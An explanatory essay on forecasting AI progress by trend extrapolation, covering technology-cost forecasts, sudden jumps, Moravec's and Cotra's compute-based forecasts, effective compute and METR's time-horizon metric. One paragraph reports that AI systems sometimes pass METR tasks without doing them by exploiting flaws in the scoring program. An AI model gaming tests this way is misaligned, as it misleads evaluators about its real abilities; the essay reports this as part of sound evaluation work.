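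The mix of technologies is also lopsided. The researchers classify 39 of the 53 as chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, just before the 1973 oil shock raised the price of the industry's main raw material. Only five of the 53 come from computer hardware or genomics, the fields that improved fastest. DNA sequencing, the fastest of all, halved in cost about every ten months, and the time horizon of AI systems has doubled faster than that. Applying the error formula to AI therefore means extrapolating beyond the range of technologies the researchers tested it on.

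Farmer and Lafond accept much of this. They call the data motley and expect better data to improve the forecasts. They also say that abrupt changes of trend occur in their sample and that their measured errors include the effect of these changes.

### Comparisons with experts and S-curves

Kahneman and Tversky's research gave reason to expect that simple statistical rules would often beat specialists, and work on energy costs has since supported this. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared past expert forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts made from the same years using Moore's and Wright's laws. The trend models' ranges included the actual 2019 cost more often, and their central estimates were closer to it. The experts' ranges for 2030 also tended to be narrower than the models'. Savage,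 Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, likewise report that experts' technology forecasts are often seriously overconfident.

But both the experts and the models expected too little progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues suspect that government policies and social and market forces changed the whole energy sector, which would have moved all the costs off their earlier trends together. Laura Díaz Anadón, one of the researchers, warns in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covers one period and a set of related technologies. Six technologies that benefit from the same subsidies provide far fewer than six independent tests. The errors are also in the opposite direction to the slight slowdown in Farmer and Lafond's long forecasts, so forecasters have no general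 correction to apply to a trend line.

*Beyond S-curves* (2022) compares straight-line extrapolation with fitting an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling. The two were similarly accurate for most technologies, but for a minority of emerging ones the S-curve's average percentage error was about a hundred times larger. This is probably because the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about its ceiling, so small changes in the data can greatly change the fitted ceiling. The paper recommends the simpler time-series model for forecasting the next stretch of a curve, but all of these technologies could still level off eventually.

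When a technology is too new to have a trend, forecasters can use the trends of similar technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method for doing this that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. Experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much customising each installation needs, which they can judge fairly well. The researchers then look up how fast costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. When they tested the method on wind power and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent.

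Forecasters who agree on a learning rate still have to choose how to model learning. *The structure of technological learning* examines the cost of electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen. A modeller has to decide, for example, whether production in one country lowers costs in another and whether experience with one design lowers the cost of others. Different defensible answers to such questions led to materially different projections, even with the same learning rate. The error formula leaves out this uncertainty because it is based on the assumption that the form of the model is correct.

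### Sudden jumps

Extrapolation can also fail when a technology suddenly advances far beyond its trend. AI Impacts spent several years looking for such jumps, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises what it found in 37 technological trends. The group measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represented. If the record span for a bridge had been growing by 5 metres a year and a new bridge beat the record by 600 metres, the jump would equal 120 years of progress.

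Ten events were each clearly worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern* and the first nuclear weapons. Another five were each clearly worth between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were so sparse or noisy that Grace did not find these departures remarkable.

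About a third of the trends contained at least one of the very large jumps. This is not a fair estimate of how often such jumps happen, because the project began with around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, many of them from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately put 12 of 50 technologies in its "big" category. It suggests that perhaps a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, or 8 per cent of the technologies. Since many of these trends ran for centuries, the chance of a jump in any given decade must be lower still.

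Whether a change counts as a jump also depends on the curve assumed for the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* reports eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876, assuming the earlier trend was linear or exponential. It reports none if the trend was hyperbolic, meaning that its growth rate kept rising.

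Farmer and Lafond saw little sign of extreme shocks in their cost data. This is compatible with AI Impacts' findings because the two groups measured different things. An industry's average cost moves slowly because one new factory changes it only a little. Many of AI Impacts' metrics are records, such as the tallest structure or the largest ship, and a single project can break a record by any margin. Trend lines for AI usually follow the best model available at each date, so they are records too, which is a reason to expect larger upward surprises in AI than the cost data suggest. Because a record cannot fall, disappointing progress appears as a long flat stretch, which AI Impacts was not looking for.

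### Forecasts of AI progress

In AI, whether a metric followed its past trend is a separate question from whether forecasters expected it to. Forecasters can be badly wrong about AI even when extrapolating the trend would have been accurate, and the reverse is also possible.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a contest in which forecasters competed for prize money by predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022 and 52 per cent by June 2025. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reported that Google's model Minerva had already reached 50.3 per cent by June 2022. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a test of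 knowledge in 57 subjects, predicting 57.1 per cent when the result was 67.5. They slightly underestimated progress on recognising actions in videos, and overestimated it on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures.

The forecasters had hardly any trend in MATH scores to accept or reject, because Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had released the benchmark only that March. Their paper did extrapolate scores from a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. If the trend held, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40 per cent. Minerva passed that score with 540 billion, or 5.4 × 10¹¹. The extrapolation was much less accurate than the forecasters' predictions. It held everything except size constant, whereas Google also trained Minerva further on mathematical text, had it write out its working, and took the most common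 answer from many attempts.

A larger set of forecasts comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 for subject experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on short-term questions). In 2025 the institute compared their AI forecasts with the results. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
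|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events given a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten, so a single low forecast does not show that a forecaster was wrong. Four surprises in a row, all in the same direction, are stronger evidence of error, but they are not independent because the same general improvement in language models lies behind all of them. The superforecasters, who are known for starting from base rates, did worse than the experts on every question. They may have based their forecasts on a class of slow-moving technologies, or the experts may have known more about what was coming.

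This record shows that people expected too little progress, but it doesn't establish that a trend line would have done better, and on MATH an early trend line did far worse. Scores capped at 100 per cent are also a poor test of trend extrapolation, because any straight line through them must eventually fail.

Surveys of AI researchers give more evidence that forecasters had been slow to believe the trends. Sarma and colleagues point out that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart. The date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. If respondents had fully accounted for the trend in the first survey, another year of the same trend should have left the dates about where they were. Either AI improved faster that year than its trend, or many respondents had expected it to slow down and changed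 their minds when it didn't.

Sarma and colleagues also say that the field lacks AGI forecasts whose outcomes are now known, and so has little to calibrate its methods against. Farmer and Lafond could pool thousands of forecasts because they had decades of annual data on the technologies they studied. Scores on leading AI benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, which is too short a period for most of the tests that made the results on costs persuasive.

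## Extrapolating computing power to the level of the brain

Scores on AI benchmarks give forecasters a few years of data at most, but records of the price of computing go back more than a century. The first people to forecast human-level AI by extrapolation used computing power as their metric. It also provided a threshold, since the human brain achieves human intelligence with a finite amount of computation. They estimated that amount, extended the price trend until that much computing became affordable, and used the resulting date as their forecast.

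### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began making such forecasts in the 1970s, when he was a student at Stanford. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he recalls building a robot that could see. Its computer needed hours to match up the views from two eyes, while human vision does far more every tenth of a second. John McCarthy, the laboratory's founder, thought that existing computers lacked only the right programs, but Moravec decided that they were about a million times too slow.

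Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation step by step:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
2. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much work for its size, matching it takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second.
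3. In 1990, $1,000 bought a computer that performed about 10⁶ instructions a second. That machine has to become 10⁸ times faster, which is 26.6 doublings.
4. Computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. At these rates the $1,000 brain-equivalent arrives in 2043, 2030 or 2017.

Moravec expected computing power to reach the level of the human brain before 2030. As a check, he used IBM's Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. He estimated that Deep Blue's chess hardware had about a thirtieth of the computing power of a human brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply only a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate evidence for the figure for Kasparov, so the check adds little support.

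Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, looks back at how his forecasts had changed.

| Forecast made | Operations a second needed | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold between 1988 and 1998 because he switched from scaling up from the retina by number of neurons to scaling up by volume. His predicted date for computers to match the brain hardly changed, partly because computers had improved faster than he expected.

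The predicted hardware became available roughly on time. By 2004 Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that exceeded the 1988 figure and cost about $6 million. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a $1,600 graphics card that performs about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. That is close to Moravec's 1998 figure if one operation counts as one instruction, but no one can run a humanlike mind on the card.

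Moravec did not claim that intelligence would appear as soon as the hardware did. He thought nobody would waste a supercomputer on imitating one person, and in 1998 he allowed about forty years for cheap machines to reach humanlike competence. He explained AI's slow start by how researchers spent their money. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers split their budgets among more and more small machines, so a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second. This is a reasonable defence of his method, but it means that a forecaster needs to know how much people will spend on a single AI system as well as the price of computing.

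*The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, estimates the brain's computing power by counting connections instead of scaling up from the retina. It multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. That is 200 times Moravec's figure, but at a doubling time of 12 to 18 months it delays the date by only 8 to 11 years. According to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Kurzweil forecast in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would reach this level in 2023. That forecast was wrong, as $1,000 bought only about 1/400 of that computing power at the price of the 2022 graphics card. Lower-precision arithmetic narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

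Kurzweil acknowledged in Edge's *The Singularity* that his claims about software were more controversial than those about hardware. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly predicted that an AI will be able to do everything a human can in 2029, and that the "Singularity", when people multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, will come in 2045. He bases these dates on a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technological progress in general grows exponentially.

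### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computation needed to run a mind, but today's AI systems also need an enormous amount of computation for training. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and when an AI project could afford it. She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOP.

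Nobody knew how many FLOP would be enough, so Cotra used six hypotheses drawn from biology. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists them in its guide to the report:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation that a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32.
- The evolution anchor is the computation performed over the whole of evolution since the first neurons.
- The genome anchor, as the French AI safety centre CeSIA explains, assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and a training process similar in structure to evolution.
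- Three neural network anchors assume a model that computes about as much per second as the brain, trained on as much data as existing trends suggest a model of that size needs.

The three neural network anchors differ in their "horizon length", which is how much experience the model must go through before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. (This is not the same as METR's time horizon.) The computation needed for training is then

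training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × horizon length in seconds × number of data points

Yudkowsky quotes the report's figures of about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and 10¹³ data points. With these figures, training requires 10²⁹ FLOP for a horizon of one second, 4 × 10³² for one hour, and 3 × 10³⁶ for one year, so the choice of horizon alone changes the estimate by a factor of about 30 million.

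Cotra turned each anchor into a probability distribution and combined the distributions, giving the three neural network anchors 65 per cent of the weight, including 30 per cent for the medium horizon. The other three anchors shared 25 per cent, and she kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all six were too low. The combined distribution gives about an even chance that 10³⁵ FLOP, a trillion times what GPT-3 used, would be enough with the algorithms of 2020.

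Cotra's forecast relied on three trends to close the gap. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise from the few million dollars that GPT-3 cost to a billion dollars in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's output.

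A rough version of Cotra's calculation starts in 2020, when a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. By 2025 a dollar buys four times as much, so a billion dollars buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Better algorithms make that equivalent to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. After that, the three trends together multiply the total by 2.4 a year. Around 2040 spending reaches its limit of about $200 billion, annual growth slows to a factor of 1.7, and the total passes 10³⁵ in about 2048. Her full model, which uses wide probability distributions, also gave a median near 2050.

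### "The trick that never works"

Yudkowsky's essay, subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", consists of imaginary arguments with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He argues that the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of only the first. Knowing that computers have as much computing power as a brain is not enough to predict when researchers will find an algorithm that makes good use of it.

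Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people take the comparison of computing power seriously only because they know less about how brains and computers use it.

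This analogy goes too far, because giving an AI program more computation has usually made it better, which is not true of giving it more electricity. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman points out that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour devoted to AI had grown by only a few, so growth in hardware probably explains more of the progress. That is a good reason to extrapolate the trend in computing power, but it does not show that the level of the brain is the right threshold for transformative AI.

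Cotra had allowed for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky doubted that a new method only reduces the computation needed for a given task. At her rate of improvement, methods had become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so researchers with the methods of 2006 and 50 times the computing power should have been able to match anything that AI systems did in 2021. He did not believe this, because in 2006 hardly anyone could train a neural network with many layers, and making the network larger did not help much.

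Yudkowsky was also suspicious of Cotra's 2020 median forecast of 2050, because the writer Charles Platt had joked that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years ahead. In 1993, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had also predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Moravec's forecasts fit the pattern less well, since they were ten, twenty, forty and forty years ahead. Yudkowsky says Moravec predicted strong AI for about 2010, but the researcher Paul Christiano looked up the passage and found a claim about hardware. Moravec had written that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would have the necessary power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030.

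Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's report is more useful for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. If training a brain-sized model by brute force would work, then by the time somebody can afford to do it, somebody will probably have built transformative AI by that method or a cheaper one. New methods can only bring the date forward, so the possibility of a new paradigm does not count against the estimate as a soft upper limit. Cotra had made a similar argument, but she still treated her result as a rough central estimate because she thought other errors could make the true date later. In the short run, for example, a project might have enough computation but lack the data.

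Karnofsky was also comfortable with the comparison to Moravec. His own median was then about 2060, and if that was right, someone who had said "2010 to 2020" in 1988 had done well for a forecast made several decades ahead. He thought most people's alternative was to assume that nothing of the kind would happen for a very long time. This defence depends on transformative AI arriving within the next few decades, which is the point in dispute.

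The upper limit holds only if the brute-force route would work, and Yudkowsky thought it probably would not. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. AI systems have improved enormously since then, which makes Karnofsky's assumption look more reasonable than it did in 2021. This isn't a clean test of Yudkowsky's guess, though, because developers have also added new training methods. Yudkowsky also conceded that the same argument could not show that the estimate was both uninformative and too late. He settled on saying that it contained almost no information about the date and that he expected AGI sooner for separate reasons.

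### Which of Cotra's inputs were wrong

In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040. The following year, Tom Davidson published a version of her model in which AI systems speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The blogger Scott Alexander reexamined her original model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), drawing on a 2025 assessment of Davidson's model by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data.

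Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of computation, even though she wrote before companies began building giant data centres for AI. She left out the length of training runs, which also increased. Her large error was to assume that algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, when Epoch AI put the figure at about 3. Cotra and Davidson expected the combined trends to multiply effective computation by 3.6 a year. Physical computation alone grew that fast, and better algorithms brought the total to 10.7. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the predicted date of AGI moved to 2030.

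Cotra's algorithmic estimate came mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which measured how much computation a program needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 it needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years, because researchers can tune their methods to a fixed benchmark but not to a transformative task that no model has yet performed. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet was easy by the standards of current AI.

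The anchors, which had attracted most of the ridicule, turned out to matter much less. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and Alexander says that a forecaster who kept only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, would get almost the same date. When a forecast spans twelve orders of magnitude, an error in the yearly growth rate shifts the date more than a fairly large error in the target.

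Alexander presents this history as encouraging for forecasters, since correcting one or two numbers would have produced a date that now looks sensible. But the corrected date has only been compared with current opinion. People who now expect AGI around 2030 have watched the same growth in computation, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right. It is also easy to find a faulty input after the event, though some readers found this one early. The blogger nostalgebraist had complained that the algorithmic forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers, and in 2022 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, guessed that progress would be faster. Hobbhahn also criticised Cotra for entering key rates as single numbers rather than ranges, which led her model to give less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as today's typical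 forecast.

### Effective compute

The quantity that Cotra extrapolated is now called effective compute. It is the physical computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. If a company uses ten times as much computation as it did in 2020, and its algorithms need only a fifth as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown fiftyfold. Physical computation is fairly easy to measure, although the developers of leading models often keep their figures secret. Estimates of the gain from algorithms vary widely.

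Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated it from a scale that combines models' results on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's capability, C, depends on its training computation, F, as follows:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, since models in the same family use the same algorithms. The average k over three families was 0.168. They then found that b rose by 0.297 a year for leading models. The computation needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

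Each family contained only four models, and the estimate depends heavily on which family k comes from. The estimated improvement in algorithms is four- or fivefold a year with the first two generations of Meta's Llama models, but about twentyfold with Llama 3.1. Extra computation seems to have helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so the formula gives a larger share of the overall progress to algorithms. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference, and their estimates range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

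Also in December 2025, the Technical Governance Team at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated the rate at 16 to 60 times a year. The table shows how each estimate changes the rough version of Cotra's calculation if the rate applies from 2020 onwards and everything else stays the same.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Where the figure comes from | Effective compute reaches 10³⁵ FLOP |
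|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Cotra's assumption | 2048 |
| 1.7-fold | Halving every 16 months, without Cotra's adjustment | 2040 |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI's figure, used by Alexander | 2033 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2029 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low end | 2026 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | 2024 |

Ho and colleagues' range, from 1 to 50, gives dates from 2024 to the 2070s. Cotra's seemingly modest adjustment for caution added about eight years. At MIRI's rates, effective compute has passed 10³⁵, the level that Cotra thought had an even chance of being enough, but AI has not transformed the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Either such rates don't hold all the way from GPT-3 to 10³⁵, or 10³⁵ was too low, or a model needs something besides computation.

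Algorithmic progress may have no single rate, because the gain from better algorithms depends on the level of performance at which someone measures it. In his comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano described a comparison between the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship and a modern one. Modern software would have let a team win that championship with about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have made the win more than 1,000 times cheaper, so hardware seems to have mattered more at the 1995 level of play. But software matters far more for playing as well as the best programs of 2015, because the old program improves too little with extra computation to reach that level. Ho and colleagues assumed that the gain is the same at every scale, since they did not have the data to test this. A forecast that reaches far beyond existing models needs the rate at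 scales where nobody has yet measured it.

Moravec's record shows the limits of extrapolating physical computation by itself. He was roughly right for decades about the hardware trend, which was steady and well measured, though it could now run into limits on chips, electricity or money. But he assumed what the hardware would be able to do, and forty years of accurate price data did not test that assumption. Effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, is a metric closer to ability, but researchers can calculate the adjustment only by checking how well models perform. It is therefore partly a measure of benchmark performance and shares the benchmarks' weaknesses. Forecasters who have to rely on measured performance anyway may do better to extrapolate it directly.

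## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

METR's time horizon rates AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person, so unlike a benchmark score, it has no ceiling at 100 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the metric and applied it to systems released since 2019. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) calls METR's graph of time horizons the most famous chart in AI.

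### How METR measures a time horizon

The first version used 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, mostly software tasks, take a person between a minute and 30 hours, and the remaining seven were eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. One mid-length task, at 56 minutes, was to infer from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. A program scores every task.

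METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. It defined each task's length as the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, except for 21 tasks whose length its researchers estimated. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and METR scored each attempt as a success or a failure. The AI systems succeeded less often on longer tasks, and the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in success rates.

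For each system, the researchers fit a logistic curve to the chance of success, p, on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For example, if h is one hour and β is 0.86, the system should succeed on 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks and 20 per cent of five-hour tasks.

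The last step is to plot the logarithm of h against each system's release date and fit a straight line to the points. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. They calculated the interval by repeating the analysis on random samples of the tasks and attempts, so it accounts for chance variation in which tasks they used, but not for the permanent shocks in Farmer and Lafond's model, which would widen the error of any forecast. The method estimates the horizons without using the release dates, so it does not force the points onto a straight line.

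A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, not to how long a system can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Completing many short tasks does not give a system a long horizon, because solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems only shows an ability to do one-hour tasks.

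### The series so far

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 systems. The first five rows of the table come from that release.

| System | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
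| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | Roughly 16 hours | Too uncertain to use |

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its graph in May 2026. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, gives the model's figure. METR warns that it cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours with the tasks it uses.

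The doubling time depends on the period and on the tasks.

| Period | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 to 2025 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 to 2025 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the first row agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest systems. In the other rows, the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made the line steeper. METR attributes these changes to the new tasks having a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It gives no interval for the 89-day figure, and whether growth sped up in 2024 is disputed.

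Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, and got a central estimate of mid-2029. A one-month horizon is about five doublings above that of Claude Opus 4.5. Counting from November 2025, five doublings would take until September 2028 if each takes 207 days, September 2027 if each takes 131 days, and February 2027 if each takes 89 days.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 in case the faster recent trend was real. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative. But the long-run trend predicted six to seven hours for a system released when Opus 4.6 was,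 which is within the measurement's interval of 5 to 66 hours, so this measurement alone could not show that the trend had changed.

### Too few long tasks

METR can estimate a system's horizon well only if its tasks include some that the system solves and some that it fails. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that the best systems failed. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. None takes more than 30 hours. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. David Rein of METR said that the organisation is serious when it calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

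In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry examined how much the results depend on the method of analysis. He began with a mistake that METR had just corrected. The original method included a penalty on steep curves (regularisation), which made every curve slightly too flat. Most of the tasks are shorter than the best systems' horizons, so a curve that is too flat starts from high success on those tasks and falls to 50 per cent at too long a task length. Removing the penalty on 3 March cut the 50 per cent horizons of recent systems by up to 20 per cent. The figure for Opus 4.6 in the table above includes the correction, but the figures from January do not.

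The logistic curve has a similar problem with easy tasks. It predicts that a strong system will almost never fail a task that takes a person a few seconds, but AI systems occasionally do. Fitting the curve to these failures flattens all of it, which raises the 50 per cent horizon. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed results were better.

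The human times are another source of error. Barry estimated that 80 per cent of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 per cent of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks recorded as longest are probably shorter than recorded, since some are in that group only because someone overestimated their length. To estimate the effect of these errors, he added extra random errors to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero error.

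The table shows what several changes do to the horizons of Opus 4.6.

| Version of the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 11 h 59 min | About 1 h 10 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | About 9 h | Just over 2 h |
| Only the tasks METR keeps private | 7 h 11 min | About 50 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

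Barry had little confidence in the size of the adjustment for errors in task length, and could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from nothing to 60 per cent. The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from the machine-learning research problems, which METR has published. Anthropic, which makes Opus 4.6, told METR that it had not trained the system on these problems. Barry suspected that they simply suit a system that is good at optimising programs, and that with so few long tasks, a handful can change the result substantially.

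These changes all lower the 50 per cent horizon, so 12 hours is probably too high. Lowering it from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes removes a little over one doubling, which would delay a forecast by only about five months if the horizon doubles every 131 days.

An error that affects only the newest systems distorts the slope more. In a January 2026 METR article on the metric's limitations, Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the original paper, argued that errors in the human times hardly affect the long-run doubling time, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. But he passed on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that if METR has systematically misjudged the longest tasks, it may have misjudged how fast progress was in 2025. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, for example, the horizon grew from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months.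 If the later figure were double the true value, the doubling time would be 6.4 months, close to the long-run rate.

METR also has to decide how to score cheating. AI systems sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the system with an ability it may not have, but counting it as a failure may penalise a system that could have solved the task honestly. Because there are so few long tasks, these decisions can noticeably change a leading system's time horizon.

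### Higher reliability

Few employers would hand over a job to a system that fails half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert the 50 per cent horizon into horizons at higher success rates, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose that a system has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of getting through the whole task then decays like a radioactive material, with the 50 per cent horizon as the half-life:

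p = 2^(−t/h)

Solving for t gives

horizon at p = h × log₂(1/p)

At 80 per cent the multiplier is 0.32, and at 99 per cent it is 0.0145. A system with a 12-hour horizon at 50 per cent should therefore have a horizon of about 3.9 hours at 80 per cent and only 10 minutes at 99 per cent.

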